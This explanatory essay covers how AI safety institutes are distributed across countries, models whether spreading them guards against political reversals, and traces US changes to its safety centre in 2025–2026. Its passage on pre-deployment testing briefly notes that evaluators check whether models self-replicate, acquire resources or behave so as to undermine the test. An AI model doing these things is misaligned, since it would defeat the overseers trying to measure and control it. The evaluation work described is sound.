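# Spreading AI safety institutions across countries as protection against political reversals

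## What AI safety capacity consists of and where it is located

AI safety research evaluates, prevents and reduces the risks of advanced AI systems, which include risks as different as deepfakes and help with bioterrorism. Governments took on this work in November 2023, when Britain hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park and the British and American governments each announced an institute to examine frontier models, the most capable models of the day. Much of the world's capacity for this work is in the United States, whose government moved away from the language of AI safety in 2025. One proposed protection is to spread institutions, staff and money over several countries, so that a political reversal in one country leaves the institutions in the others working. How much protection this gives depends on what a government can take away and what already exists elsewhere.

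### The five inputs

AI safety capacity means the mandate, money, staff, computing power and model access that let an organisation study or test advanced AI for serious risks. An organisation that tests frontier models needs all five, and a different party may control each.

A mandate is the authority, or at least the assignment, to do the work. If an institute's mandate rests on an executive decision rather than a statute, the next executive can reverse it. The EU AI Office has a statutory mandate. Article 56 of the EU's AI Act obliged it to develop codes of practice for the developers of frontier models by 2 May 2025. The US AI Safety Institute had no statutory mandate, and in October 2024 a group of companies including Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI asked Congress to authorise it in law before the end of the year, according to Gregory Allen and Georgia Adamson's *The AI Safety Institute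 International Network* (Center for Strategic and International Studies, 2024).

Money comes from treasuries, companies and donors. South Korea, for instance, pledged $1.8 million a year for four years to research on detecting and limiting the risks of AI-generated content, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce. Staff are harder to conjure up than a budget line, because few people know how to test a frontier model. The head of METR, an American nonprofit that does such tests, said in 2026 that it was struggling to hire enough researchers, as reported in Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*

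Testing a model requires enough computing power to run it many times. Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta published in 2024, has 405 billion parameters, the numbers set during training. At two bytes each, they take up about 810 gigabytes of memory, slightly more than ten 80-gigabyte data-centre chips can hold.

Llama's parameters are public, so anyone with that hardware can examine it. The fifth input is access from the developer, which testers need to examine a closed model. In August 2024 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said his company was working with the US institute on an agreement to give the institute early access to OpenAI's next model.

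### What an AI safety institute does

An AI safety institute is a government body that tests advanced AI and develops the science of testing. Some have been renamed, including Britain's UK AISI, which became the AI Security Institute in February 2025. Britain and the United States set up the first two to give their governments the technical capacity to judge the safety of cutting-edge models, according to TIME. Before then, a ministry that wanted to know whether a model could help someone make a weapon relied largely on the developer's word.

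CSIS describes three main functions of AI safety institutes: research, testing, and guidance for industry and government. A single public body rarely has all three. Elizabeth Kelly, then director of the US institute, argued that they support one another, since research improves the tests and the tests show what the guidance should cover. Most institutes also promote their guidelines abroad and bring together outside experts. As of November 2024, only the EU AI Office, among the bodies CSIS surveyed, was responsible for investigating breaches of the law.

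In pre-deployment testing, an outside body examines a model before its public release. The timing matters because the developer can still add safeguards or hold the model back. A developer cannot recall an open-weight model, which is one whose parameters it has published.

Testers first decide what they want to find out about a model. According to Business Standard, METR examines whether models can find and exploit weaknesses in computer systems, copy themselves or acquire resources, and whether they behave in ways that could undermine the test. The testers then choose or build tasks to answer the question. Next, they try to get the model's best performance by rewriting prompts and adjusting settings, a process called elicitation. A model that fails a task after one clumsy prompt may succeed after twenty careful ones, so a tester who stops too early may wrongly report that a danger is absent.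 Afterwards, the testers read transcripts to find faults in the test and estimate the uncertainty in the results. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* includes most of these steps among the points on which the institutes have agreed.

Most institutes test models by voluntary agreement because they have no legal power to demand them. Kelly told CSIS in 2024 that all the leading frontier developers had committed to work with her institute on tests. The companies had their own reasons to agree, since a favourable result from a government tester can reassure customers. The letters to Congress also presented the institute as a source of certainty and as a help to firms too small to test models in-house. Allen and Adamson compare the arrangement to the US road safety agency's crash tests, whose star ratings carmakers use in their advertising. Microsoft, which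 signed the October letter, also helped fund their report. The comparison fails in an important way because a crash tester can buy a car from a dealer, while an institute can get an unreleased model only from the company that made it and must stop testing if that company ends the agreement.

### Where the capacity sits

AI developers have the most complete set of inputs for safety work, since they already have the models, computers and money. Damien Ma and Binyi Yang write in Carnegie Endowment's *Who’s Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?* that an American company releases a leading model every few months and a Chinese open-weight model follows close behind. The main exception to this two-country pattern is Google DeepMind, which is based in London but owned by an American company.

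The number of people working on safety at these companies is disputed. Mint's *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?*, an opinion column from March 2026, cites an estimate by Glass.ai, a London business intelligence firm, that 373 people work on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, a little over 3 per cent of their more than 11,000 employees. Glass.ai searched LinkedIn profiles, company websites and news articles, and it included temporary fellows and people who hunt for software flaws in return for rewards. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all called the estimate too low, but none gave its own figure. Even the disputed figure for Anthropic, 119, is about four times the top of the range of 20 to 30 staff that CSIS described as usual for an established government institute in late 2024. A cut in public spending would not affect company teams, but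 they are not independent, and most of them work under American law.

The independent research groups are smaller and have to ask AI companies for access. METR, the best known of those that test models, assessed risks at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in 2026. Others work mainly on policy, including GovAI, which has people in both London and Washington. Many of these groups rely on a few donors.

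A headcount by country would best show how this capacity is distributed, but an accurate one is difficult to make. *AI Safety Ecosystem Research notes* (2026) comes from a contractor who spent several weeks in spring 2026 mapping the field for MATS, a programme that trains safety researchers. One person held senior positions at four organisations. Contractors, including this one, were not on any organisation's list, and some groups spend only about a fifth of their effort on AI. The contractor expected MATS to publish the results later that year.

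The most useful substitute is a count of publications by the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a research project at Georgetown University. ETO's *AI safety* reports 11,829 articles from 2019 to 2024 with at least one author at an American organisation, 21 per cent of the world total, and 6,772 with an author at a Chinese one, 12 per cent. Germany is a distant third with 2,588, followed by Britain with 2,471 and India with 2,327. Canada has 1,486, Australia 1,186, France 1,159 and Japan 931. Among the most cited tenth of articles, the American share rises to 30 per cent and the Chinese share to 16 per cent. Universities produce much of this research. Carnegie Mellon has the most articles, with 646, followed by Tsinghua University in Beijing with 588. Seven of the ten most productive organisations are American.

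These figures come from a machine learning model that ETO's staff trained to pick out safety articles from a very large collection. The model makes mistakes, and it uses what ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* calls "a very broad definition". An article counts once for each country where one of its authors has an institution, whatever the author's nationality, so a paper from Texas and Tokyo counts for both the United States and Japan. ETO's *Documentation* adds that the count omits articles without an English title or abstract, which affects China most, and all unpublished research, which includes much of what companies do. Some articles have no country information.

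Comparing editions is even riskier. For 2018 to 2023, ETO gave the United States 30 per cent of about 45,000 articles, or about 13,500. The newer edition drops 2018, an early year in a fast-growing field, and adds 2024, yet it counts fewer American articles. The data or the classification must have changed, so the fall from 30 to 21 per cent is no evidence of an American decline. The top two countries rank in the same order in both editions, and that ranking is safer to rely on.

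A narrower definition gives a far smaller field. *How much of ML research is about AI safety?* (2026) used a language model to sort all 55,794 papers accepted by the three main machine learning conferences from 2019 to 2026 (the last conference of 2026 had yet to take place). It classed 2,328 of them as AI safety. The study breaks these down by organisation but not by country, and the large developers again stand out. Google DeepMind has authors on 107 of the papers, OpenAI on 74 and Anthropic on 51. Mila, a research institute in Montreal, led 46 under a fairly generous rule of attribution. But of the 954 safety papers from 2026 with a retrievable text, only 150 had a link to one of the dedicated safety organisations or funders on the study's list. Most of the growth now comes from researchers without such links, who would presumably go on publishing if a safety institute closed, though few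 of them could take over its tests of unreleased models.

General figures on AI talent are a poor guide to safety work. Ma and Yang tracked authors at the NeurIPS conference and found that three-quarters of their 2025 group worked in China or the United States, with more in China, according to Hindustan Times' *The two-horse AI talent race* (2026). In safety, the United States is ahead. Publication counts may even overstate China's position, because a professor who writes one safety paper a year adds to ETO's count without adding a permanent team. ChinaTalk's *China's AI Safety Money Problem* reports that China has only a handful of full-time safety posts outside poorly funded doctoral programmes, and almost no money for independent groups.

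### The International Network

The government institutes outside the United States are the obvious places for capacity to spread to, and they now have a common forum. Gina Raimondo, the US secretary of commerce, launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes at the Seoul summit in May 2024. Germany and Italy had signed the founding statement and looked like possible members, but in September the US government announced that Kenya would take the last seat instead. This left Germany and Italy represented only through the EU.

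The International Network of AI Safety Institutes first met in San Francisco on 20 and 21 November 2024 (American National Standards Institute, *U.S. Launches International AI Safety Network with Global Partners*, 2024), with the United States as chair. Its mission statement (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2024) described its members as "AI safety institutes and government mandated offices", which covered the several members that had no institute. The table, drawn mostly from CSIS, shows each member's status that month.

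| Member | Body | Parent body | Founding date |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | AI Safety Institute | Department for Science, Innovation and Technology | November 2023 |
| United States | AI Safety Institute | National Institute of Standards and Technology | Announced November 2023, at work from early 2024 |
| European Union | AI Office | European Commission | Early 2024 |
| Japan | AI Safety Institute | Information-technology Promotion Agency | Early 2024 |
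| Singapore | AI Safety Institute, at the Digital Trust Centre | Nanyang Technological University | Early 2024 |
| Canada | AI Safety Institute | Federal government | Plan announced April 2024 |
| South Korea | AI Safety Institute | Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute | Plan announced May 2024 |
| France | Evaluation programme, no institute yet | Two public research bodies, LNE and Inria | Programme announced May 2024 |
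| Australia | No institute yet | None | None |
| Kenya | No institute yet | None | None |

France has since created a National Institute for AI Evaluation and Security, which appears alongside the Canadian and Singaporean institutes in UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). In July 2026 the group had the same ten members and a new name without the word "safety", and Britain was coordinating its work for the year.

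Before the San Francisco meeting, experts from the American, British and Singaporean institutes led a first joint test, using Llama 3.1 405B, a model they could all obtain without asking permission. They examined its general academic knowledge, its performance in several languages, and its tendency to make up facts not found in a supplied text. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce, the exercise showed that small differences in method can alter the results. This makes it harder for one institute to continue another's work. Closed models are harder to share, and CSIS warned at the time that institutes might face legal limits on passing one another sensitive information about them.

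## The argument for spreading institutions, and its mathematics

A second institute in another country protects safety work only if that institute can keep working when the first one stops. That depends on what the two share, such as a political climate or a supplier, so the number of institutes is a poor measure of protection.

### Diversification, hedging, redundancy and insurance

Geographic diversification means placing capacity in several jurisdictions so that no single government can remove all of it. Suppose a donor who pays for ten researchers in Washington moves five of the posts to London. A hostile decision in Washington now eliminates five posts instead of ten, but a hostile decision in London, which would previously have eliminated none, also eliminates five. If the two capitals are equally risky, the donor loses the same number of posts on average as before but is less likely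 to lose all ten at once.

A hedge has to do more, because it must keep or gain value when the main holding loses it. The London posts would be a hedge against Washington if British ministers responded to an American retreat by raising the budget, or if the London team could hire the testers Washington had dismissed. If London cuts its budget whenever Washington does, funding posts in both cities gives the donor very little protection.

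Two bodies are redundant if either can do the other's work, wherever they are. An institute that tests whether models help with biological weapons cannot replace one that tests whether they help with cyberattacks. Two teams in the same Washington building could replace each other perfectly and still lose their funding in the same vote.

Insurance pays out after a loss. For example, a group of donors might promise a year's salaries to any team that loses its government grant. This would keep the team together while it looked for a new home, but it could not restore a legal mandate or secure a developer's agreement to hand over an unreleased model.

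### The five premises

In *AI and Catastrophic Risk*, Yoshua Bengio (2023), who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on deep learning, proposed a network of nonprofit laboratories in several democracies to develop AI systems that could defend people against a rogue AI. He feared that one democratic country might control the most advanced systems and then suffer a political event that crippled its democracy. He argued that several countries working together would provide "a safeguard against political downturns", because if one country's democracy failed, the others would have AI of comparable power. The laboratories would share their results with one another but keep much of the work from the public. Governments would provide most of the money without controlling the research.

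Bengio was writing about laboratories that build AI, and about the abuse of power more than the loss of a budget. For bodies that test and study AI, the argument rests on five premises:

1. One government can destroy much of the world's capacity quickly, through a political shock: a sudden decision that removes or redirects any of the five inputs.
2. Governments do not do so together.
3. Bodies elsewhere can work without that government's inputs.
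4. Those bodies, or people who move to them, can do the lost work.
5. The protection is worth its cost.

If the first premise is false, there is little to protect against. The second fails if there is a common shock, an event that harms capacity in many countries at once. *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety* (Kraus, 2025) points out that a Group of Seven statement on AI issued in 2025 did not contain the word "safety", which is one sign of a shared change of mood. The third premise fails if there is input dependence, meaning that a body in one country relies on something another country can withhold. The fourth, which is about substitution, fails if a surviving institute is well funded and busy but does nothing to replace the tests that stopped elsewhere.

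Each of these premises can be partly true, and moderate doubts about several of them compound. Suppose that after a shock in Washington there is a 70 per cent chance that another government keeps supporting its institute. If it does, suppose there is a 70 per cent chance that the institute still has the inputs it needs, and if it has them, a 70 per cent chance that it can do the lost work. The chance of all three is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 34 per cent. These percentages, like all the probabilities and budgets in the examples below, are illustrative, not estimates for any real institute.

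### How correlation limits diversification

Investors face the same problem when they divide money among shares, and the standard calculation applies here too. Suppose there are n bodies of equal size, and the amount of safety work each delivers varies from year to year with variance σ², the average squared distance from its mean. Let ρ be the correlation between the amounts any two bodies deliver, which is 0 when they have no linear relation and 1 when they rise and fall exactly in step.

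The variance of the bodies' total output is the sum of n variances and n(n − 1) covariances, one for each ordered pair of different bodies. Each covariance equals ρσ². Dividing the total by n gives the average output per body, and this divides the variance by n²:

Variance of the average = [nσ² + n(n − 1)ρσ²] / n² = σ²[1/n + (1 − 1/n)ρ]

As n grows, the first term in the brackets shrinks towards zero and the second approaches ρ. Therefore, if ρ is positive, adding more bodies cannot push the variance below ρσ².

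With five uncorrelated bodies, the variance falls to 20 per cent of σ². With five bodies at a correlation of 0.5, it falls only to 60 per cent, and doubling the number of bodies to ten lowers it only to 55 per cent. Reducing the correlation helps far more. If the original five bodies reduce their correlation from 0.5 to 0.2, perhaps by finding different funders and suppliers, the variance falls from 60 to 36 per cent.

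A true hedge is negatively correlated with the main holding. Two bodies with a correlation of −0.5 reduce the variance to 25 per cent of σ², compared with 50 per cent for two uncorrelated ones. An institute that expands when Washington retreats therefore gives more protection than one that is unaffected.

The formula assumes bodies of equal size, but AI safety capacity is spread very unevenly. If one country holds 70 per cent of it and three others hold 10 per cent each, the variance with no correlation is 0.7² + 3 × 0.1², or 52 per cent of σ². Four equal shares would give 25 per cent. Three small institutes abroad therefore steady the total much less than three equal-sized ones would.

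Correlations may also rise in a crisis, when diversification is most needed. National stock markets tend to move together more closely at such times. Safety institutes could too, if governments that normally set their own AI policies all reacted to one trade dispute or one election in a powerful country. A correlation measured in quiet years would then underestimate the correlation in a crisis.

### The chance that every body fails

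An unexpectedly good year raises variance just as an unexpectedly bad one does, so someone who mainly fears that independent testing will disappear needs to know the probability that all the bodies fail in the same period. A body fails when it can no longer do useful tests.

Suppose three bodies each have a 30 per cent chance of failing. If the failures are independent, the chance that all three fail is 0.3³, or 2.7 per cent.

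Now suppose that part of each body's 30 per cent risk comes from a common shock that has a 20 per cent probability and makes all three fail. Each body must then have a 12.5 per cent risk of failing when the shock does not come, because 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.125 = 0.3. The chance that all three fail is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.125³, or about 20.2 per cent. This is more than seven times the chance if the failures were independent, although each body's own risk is still 30 per cent.

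In a third case, all the bodies need permission from the same government, which has a 30 per cent chance of refusing them all. If there is no other risk, the probability that they all fail is 30 per cent, however many there are. Any further risks of their own can only raise that probability.

| Number of bodies | All fail, independent risks | All fail, common shock of 20% | All fail, one shared permission |
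|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| 2 | 9% | 21.3% | 30% |
| 3 | 2.7% | 20.2% | 30% |
| 5 | 0.2% | 20.0% | 30% |

Under the common shock, adding a second body achieves nearly all the possible reduction, and adding a fifth achieves almost nothing. If many governments are likely to turn against safety work together, a planner should stop adding countries early and look for a body that would survive the shared cause. A university group with an endowment might outlast a political change that closed every government institute.

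The same calculation bears on an argument about international organisations. Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020), in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, compared a single global body for AI with a patchwork of smaller ones, using the history of trade, environmental and health agreements. They warned that a central body is brittle, because lobbyists need to win over only one institution and its public failure could discredit later, better proposals. A decentralised system would fail in the same way only if all its parts failed at once.

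That is correct, but the table shows that the result depends heavily on how often "at once" happens. Cihon and colleagues note that it could happen if powerful actors, who can afford to send representatives to every forum, capture them all. They also argue that brittleness depends more on design than on centralisation. A central body can protect itself with regular renegotiation or with sunset clauses, which end a rule on a fixed date unless members renew it.

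A real case of shared permission arose in June 2026, when a US directive required Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models until the government lifted the controls, according to Brookings. Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey (2026) responded to that summer's events with a more radical proposal than a network of testers. In *Access is Not Safety*, they propose that mid-sized economies pool computing power, energy, talent and data to build their own frontier models. Members would have guaranteed access to at least one family of models and a say in how developers train it.

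The partnership would remove the need for one permission but leave others in place. Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey acknowledge that it would not produce chips, that Europe has roughly a tenth of the operational AI computing power of the United States, and that nobody has yet demonstrated the newest methods of training across distant data centres at the largest scale. Safety would not automatically come first in the partnership. Testers would still need access to American models, since testing a European model would not show what an American one can do.

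Bengio's network has a similar weakness. He wanted a multilateral umbrella organisation to coordinate the laboratories, set safety standards and possibly pool computing power and some of the money. He also insisted that the laboratories should not come under a single strong authority, because that would create a single point of failure. Both aims are reasonable, but if the umbrella organisation controls a resource, all the laboratories could lose it at once. Pooling computing power would strengthen each laboratory in normal times but make its survival depend on the pool.

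### Fixed costs and the value of a spare

Spreading institutions also costs money before any extra work begins. Each site needs managers, secure computers and legal agreements with developers. Cihon and colleagues note that fragmented organisations each have to invest in the same scarce machine learning experts. CEPA, a transatlantic policy think tank, adds that developers could face a patchwork of overlapping evaluations if every government developed its own standards.

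Suppose the budget is 100, and each site has a fixed cost of 20 and an independent 30 per cent chance of failing. One site leaves 80 for work, two leave 60 and four leave 20.

| Sites | Capacity if all survive | Chance that some capacity survives | Average surviving capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 | 0.70 | 56 |
| 2 | 60 | 0.91 | 42 |
| 4 | 20 | 0.99 | 14 |

A planner who wants the most work on average should choose one site. Spreading makes sense only if the first units of capacity are worth much more than later ones. That may well be true of testing, since adding one competent independent test where there was none helps more than slightly enlarging a good team.

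The answer also depends on how small a team can be and still do useful work. Suppose a task needs 25 units of capacity. A single site completes it with probability 0.70. Two sites have 30 units each, so either can do it alone, and the probability rises to 0.91. Three sites have about 13 units each, so at least two must survive and work together, which lowers the probability to 0.78. Four sites have the highest chance that at least one survives, but they cannot do the task even if all of them do. Two sites are therefore best in this example.

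For work without such a threshold, the choice between one site and two can be close. Suppose the value of capacity grows with its square root, so four times the capacity is worth twice as much. One site then has an expected value of 6.26, slightly more than the 6.10 for two sites. If the fixed cost falls from 20 to 10, two sites are better, with an expected value of 7.04 against 6.64 for one. Governments that already have an institute have paid much of the fixed cost, so giving it more work is usually cheaper protection than founding a new one.

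Correlation again weakens the case for two sites. With the common shock described above, the chance that at least one of the two survives is 0.79 instead of 0.91. The planner still gives up 20 units of capacity but raises the chance of survival by only 9 percentage points, compared with 21 if the risks are independent.

### Which tasks need one excellent body and which need many

These calculations add up the work of different bodies as if it were interchangeable, which is wrong for some tasks. *From weakest-link to best-shot* (Hirshleifer, 1983) distinguishes three ways in which efforts combine into a public good, a benefit that everyone can use whether or not they contributed to it. Under the summation rule, the amount available is the total of all contributions. Under the best-shot rule it is the largest single contribution, and under the weakest-link rule it is the smallest.

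The economist Hal Varian, in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, illustrates the rules with the defence of a city. If the strength of one wall depends on everyone's combined labour, efforts add up. If attackers come over the lowest point of the wall, the city's safety depends on the builder who does the least. If there are several walls and only the highest matters, it depends on the builder who does the most.

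Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues (2025), in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, apply similar categories to AI. They classify developing shared assessment standards as a combined-effort problem because it needs broad participation. Basic safety monitoring is a weakest-link problem, since unsafe development in one place could endanger everyone. Achieving a breakthrough in formal verification, which uses mathematical proof to establish how a system will behave, is a best-shot problem. For best-shot problems, they suggest concentrating resources and distributing the solution.

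Testing for dangerous capabilities also roughly follows the best-shot rule. If nine teams fail to get a model to help with a weapon and the tenth succeeds, the tenth result is what matters. An excellent team can therefore be worth more than ten average ones. But if a political shock shuts down the best team, the world's ability to find such dangers falls to the level of the second best, so a planner should build one strong backup team in another country before adding several small institutes.

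It is less clear whether fundamental research should be spread across countries or concentrated. Only the first solution counts, which favours a large, concentrated effort if the right approach is already known. If it is not, independent attempts are valuable in themselves. Bengio gives this as a separate reason for having several laboratories, because research does well when groups pursue different approaches and share their progress. On this argument, a country could justify its own laboratory even if it thought a political shock elsewhere was unlikely.

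Much everyday safety work follows the summation rule. Building test tasks, checking other teams' results and examining models in many languages all benefit from more people, and losing one site removes roughly that site's share of the total. Geographic diversification works best for this kind of work, and the variance formula applies to it most directly.

Spreading institutions does little for weakest-link tasks. When several institutes hold the same confidential details of an unreleased model, a thief needs to break into only the least secure of them. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* similarly suggests that a single project to build advanced AI may be easier to protect because there is less to attack. Rules for developers can have the same weakness, since strict supervision gives limited protection if companies can move risky work to the country with the loosest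 rules. In Varian's model, when contributors' costs differ, adding more of them makes a system more reliable if it depends on their total effort and less reliable if it depends on the weakest contributor.

Hirshleifer also found that when people contribute voluntarily, the shortfall is smallest under the weakest-link rule, where each person knows that slacking will lower the result for all, and largest under the best-shot rule, where each can hope that someone else will make the winning effort. *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (Harrison and Hirshleifer 1989) strongly supported these predictions with laboratory experiments in which participants contributed in turn. National pride or security fears may lead governments to pay for work that a selfish player would leave to others. Still, the theory gives a reason to expect too few strong spares, because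 every government can rely on the leading institute as long as it stays open.

Varian's model also gives some reason to expect substitution after that day. When efforts add up, the participant with the highest ratio of benefit to cost does all the work. If that participant withdraws, the one with the next highest ratio has a reason to take over, but only up to the lower level that suits its own interests. If the leader would provide 100 units and the runner-up, left alone, would provide 60, a shock that removes the leader reduces the total to 60, not to zero. In the model, however, the runner-up can expand immediately, whereas a real institute first has to recruit testers and win the trust of developers.

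### The objection from American politics

All the examples so far assume that building capacity abroad doesn't affect the risk at home. The policy writer Anton Leicht disputes this assumption in *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*. He criticizes safety work in middle powers (countries other than the United States and China with some economic or diplomatic weight) that aims to influence how American companies develop AI. He includes European regulation, campaigns for treaties and attempts to find economic leverage over Washington.

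Leicht argues that such work rarely succeeds, because an American developer that finds a foreign rule too burdensome can ask its own government for help, and European governments have reason to fear retaliation. He also thinks it does damage in the United States, where safety advocates have to answer the charge that they want to import European ideas of government. Finally, it takes people and money from a small movement, and advocates lose credibility with their own governments when they ask those governments to sacrifice national interests for a global cause.

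If he is right about the backlash, spreading institutions across countries can make a political shock more likely. Suppose that a new institute abroad raises the American body's risk of failure from 30 to 40 per cent, and that the foreign institute has an independent risk of 30 per cent. The chance of losing both is 12 per cent, far below the 30 per cent chance of losing everything with the American body alone. But the largest and best-connected body is now more likely to fail, and for a best-shot task that could outweigh the gain.

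Leicht's evidence for the backlash is mainly his own reading of American politics, and it concerns attempts to constrain American companies. Companies have much less reason to resent testing they agreed to, so his argument is stronger against regulators abroad than against institutes that developers have chosen to work with. The point about scarce staff applies to both.

His own proposal would also reduce input dependence. He wants safety experts in middle powers to help their governments prepare for criminal misuse of AI, economic disruption and conflict. Much of this work, such as strengthening a country's defences against attacks that AI makes easier, can continue without early access to an American model. It would preserve expertise abroad after a shock in Washington, though it would not replace pre-deployment tests.

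Institutions in different countries can still share political risk if they have the same allies. Leicht, in *Unbundling the AI Safety Pitch*, observes that safety organisations are closely allied and that outsiders see them that way, so a political or public relations setback for one affects the rest. A new office in Ottawa with the same donors and reputation as its parent in Washington would still share that risk. A funder who wants lower correlation would have to vary the institutions' political allies and sources of money as well as their locations.

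## How the US government changed its AI safety body in 2025 and 2026

The first premise of the argument for spreading institutions is that one government can quickly destroy much of the world's AI safety capacity. The US AI Safety Institute is the best test of this premise so far. Since January 2025 the Trump administration has renamed the institute twice, rewritten its mandate, removed a director and stopped its reports on models, but the institute was still open in November 2026. Some of the most visible changes had little effect on its work, while others stopped outsiders from seeing its results.

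### Two new names

President Trump revoked President Biden's AI order on 20 January 2025, the day he took office, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Biden's order, signed in October 2023, had imposed testing and reporting requirements on AI developers, as the law firm Linklaters explains in *New U.S. AI Executive Order Favors Tech Innovation While Prioritizing Security*. The revocation ended those requirements but did not close the institute, whose agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic were voluntary.

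Vice President JD Vance set out the new administration's attitude at the AI Action Summit in Paris on 11 February 2025. He said he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety, and warned that excessive regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off. He added that this was no reason to drop every safety concern. The speech signalled to officials and foreign governments that the word "safety" had fallen out of favour, though it changed no law or budget.

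In June 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI. He justified the change by saying that national security had for too long been used as a cover for censorship and regulation. The centre would instead help American companies innovate, and would check that their commercial systems met national security standards.

The second renaming came in autumn 2026, when CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Trump had begun calling artificial intelligence "super intelligence" in September, according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*. The National Science Foundation now uses the term for the AI research it funds. The centre's parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), has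 retitled its 2017 topic page *Super intelligence*, but still describes its work there as research, testing, guidelines and standards. The autumn renaming was part of a change of vocabulary across the government and is weak evidence of any change at the centre itself. The June 2025 renaming mattered more because it came with a new mandate.

### A narrower mandate

Lutnick kept CAISI's model testing but tied it to national security. He directed it to focus on demonstrable risks, such as models helping with cyberattacks or with biological or chemical weapons. He also directed it to examine foreign adversaries' AI systems and to resist foreign rules that the administration considered burdensome for American companies.

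The AI Action Plan of July 2025, a set of nearly a hundred federal actions according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025), gave CAISI more tasks. CAISI was to evaluate frontier models for national security risks and check Chinese models for censorship and official propaganda. It was also to help run an AI information-sharing centre with the Department of Homeland Security, according to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Trump EO Starts the Next Phase of AI Cybersecurity Policy*. NIST was to delete references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from its general guidance on AI risk.

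The Congressional Research Service describes an apparent shift from AI safety, such as building human values into systems, to AI security, such as protecting them from cyberattacks. The shift matters less for the gravest misuse, because testing whether a model can help someone make a pathogen involves the same work under either name. It does reduce work on social harms, and possibly research on whether models will stay under human control, which is harder to classify as a weapons risk.

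A larger change came on 2 June 2026, when Trump signed Executive Order 14409. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), does not mention CAISI. It directs the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's cybersecurity agency to design a classified test of models' cyber capabilities, with NIST as just one of the bodies they must consult. The director of the NSA decides which models are powerful enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to their first outside partners. An earlier draft set this period at 90 days, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). The order explicitly rules out any compulsory licence.

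In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and applies it, with no outside expert to catch mistakes. She proposes that government-funded research centres, which do not depend on developers for money, assess the evaluation standards. The Congressional Research Service points out that developers can decline to take part, that 30 days may be too short to find some dangers, and that the order comes with no new money.

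The order took less from CAISI than its wording implies. It covers only cyber capabilities, so it provides no substitute for tests on biological or chemical weapons. By October the centre had a role in the new framework, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). But it no longer had the leading role in deciding which models deserve the closest attention. Congress had not put the centre's mandate into law, although a House committee had approved a bill to do so.

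### The same budget, but a succession of directors

CAISI's appropriation for the 2026 fiscal year was $10 million, the same as in each of the two years before, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. Inflation has reduced what that buys, and there are more models to test. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* puts the centre's total funding for 2026 at about $15 million, because it also received a $10 million federal loan spread over two years.

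CAISI's budget is still very small. AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, published in November 2026, puts the American allocation at about one-eighth of the British institute's budget, while Transformer puts the British budget at almost six times CAISI's. Eight times the $10 million allocation is $80 million, and six times the $15 million total with the loan is $90 million, so the two comparisons roughly agree. The shortage began under Biden, so it is not evidence of a political attack. Michael Kratsios, Trump's chief science adviser, told a House committee in July 2026 that CAISI "can certainly benefit from more resources", explaining that people who can test models could easily earn more in the private sector. Jay Obernolte, the Republican congressman who questioned him, thought the centre would eventually need close to $100 million a year.

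The centre had much more trouble keeping its leaders. Elizabeth Kelly, its first director, left in February 2025. That month the press reported that NIST was preparing to dismiss about 500 people, many of them recent hires still on probation. A new institute has many such hires, so the threat alone gave its staff a reason to look for other jobs. NIST dismissed a little over 70 probationary employees in March, but it is unclear how many of them worked at the institute.

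In April 2026 the job went to Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher. The White House removed him after four days, partly because of its hostility to Anthropic, according to Transformer. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after a few months. In November the centre still had no permanent director, and the head of NIST was filling in, AP reported.

AP also mentions other departures but gives no number. In mid-2026 the centre still had a core of very capable people, including Paul Christiano, who once led model alignment work at OpenAI and still had the title of head of AI safety. Transformer wrote that the centre was widely thought to have some of the strongest technical talent in Washington. Transformer is a sympathetic outlet whose main funder, Coefficient Giving, also funds AI safety work, but its assessment is evidence against any claim that the administration emptied the centre.

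Even so, losing two directors in a few months probably does more harm than losing two lower-ranking staff. A director negotiates with developers, asks for funding and can refuse to soften an unwelcome finding. The removal of Burns may also deter other candidates, because most people who know how to test frontier models have worked for one of a few companies, and any of those companies could fall out with a president.

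### Testing went on, and the reports stopped

In 2024 the institute had agreements with two developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, which NIST later renegotiated to fit Lutnick's directives and the AI Action Plan. On 5 May 2026 the institute announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, in NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. The new agreements cover testing before and after a model's release, including on classified premises. Developers often provide versions with weakened safeguards or none, so testers can see what a model can do if someone gets around its protections. Specialists from other agencies can take part through a joint task force.

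By then the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of advanced models that were still unreleased. This is good evidence that the work continued despite political hostility to the word "safety". It is weaker evidence of how much work the centre was doing, because NIST reported the total itself, and the figure covers the whole period since the centre began, with no breakdown by year or depth of test.

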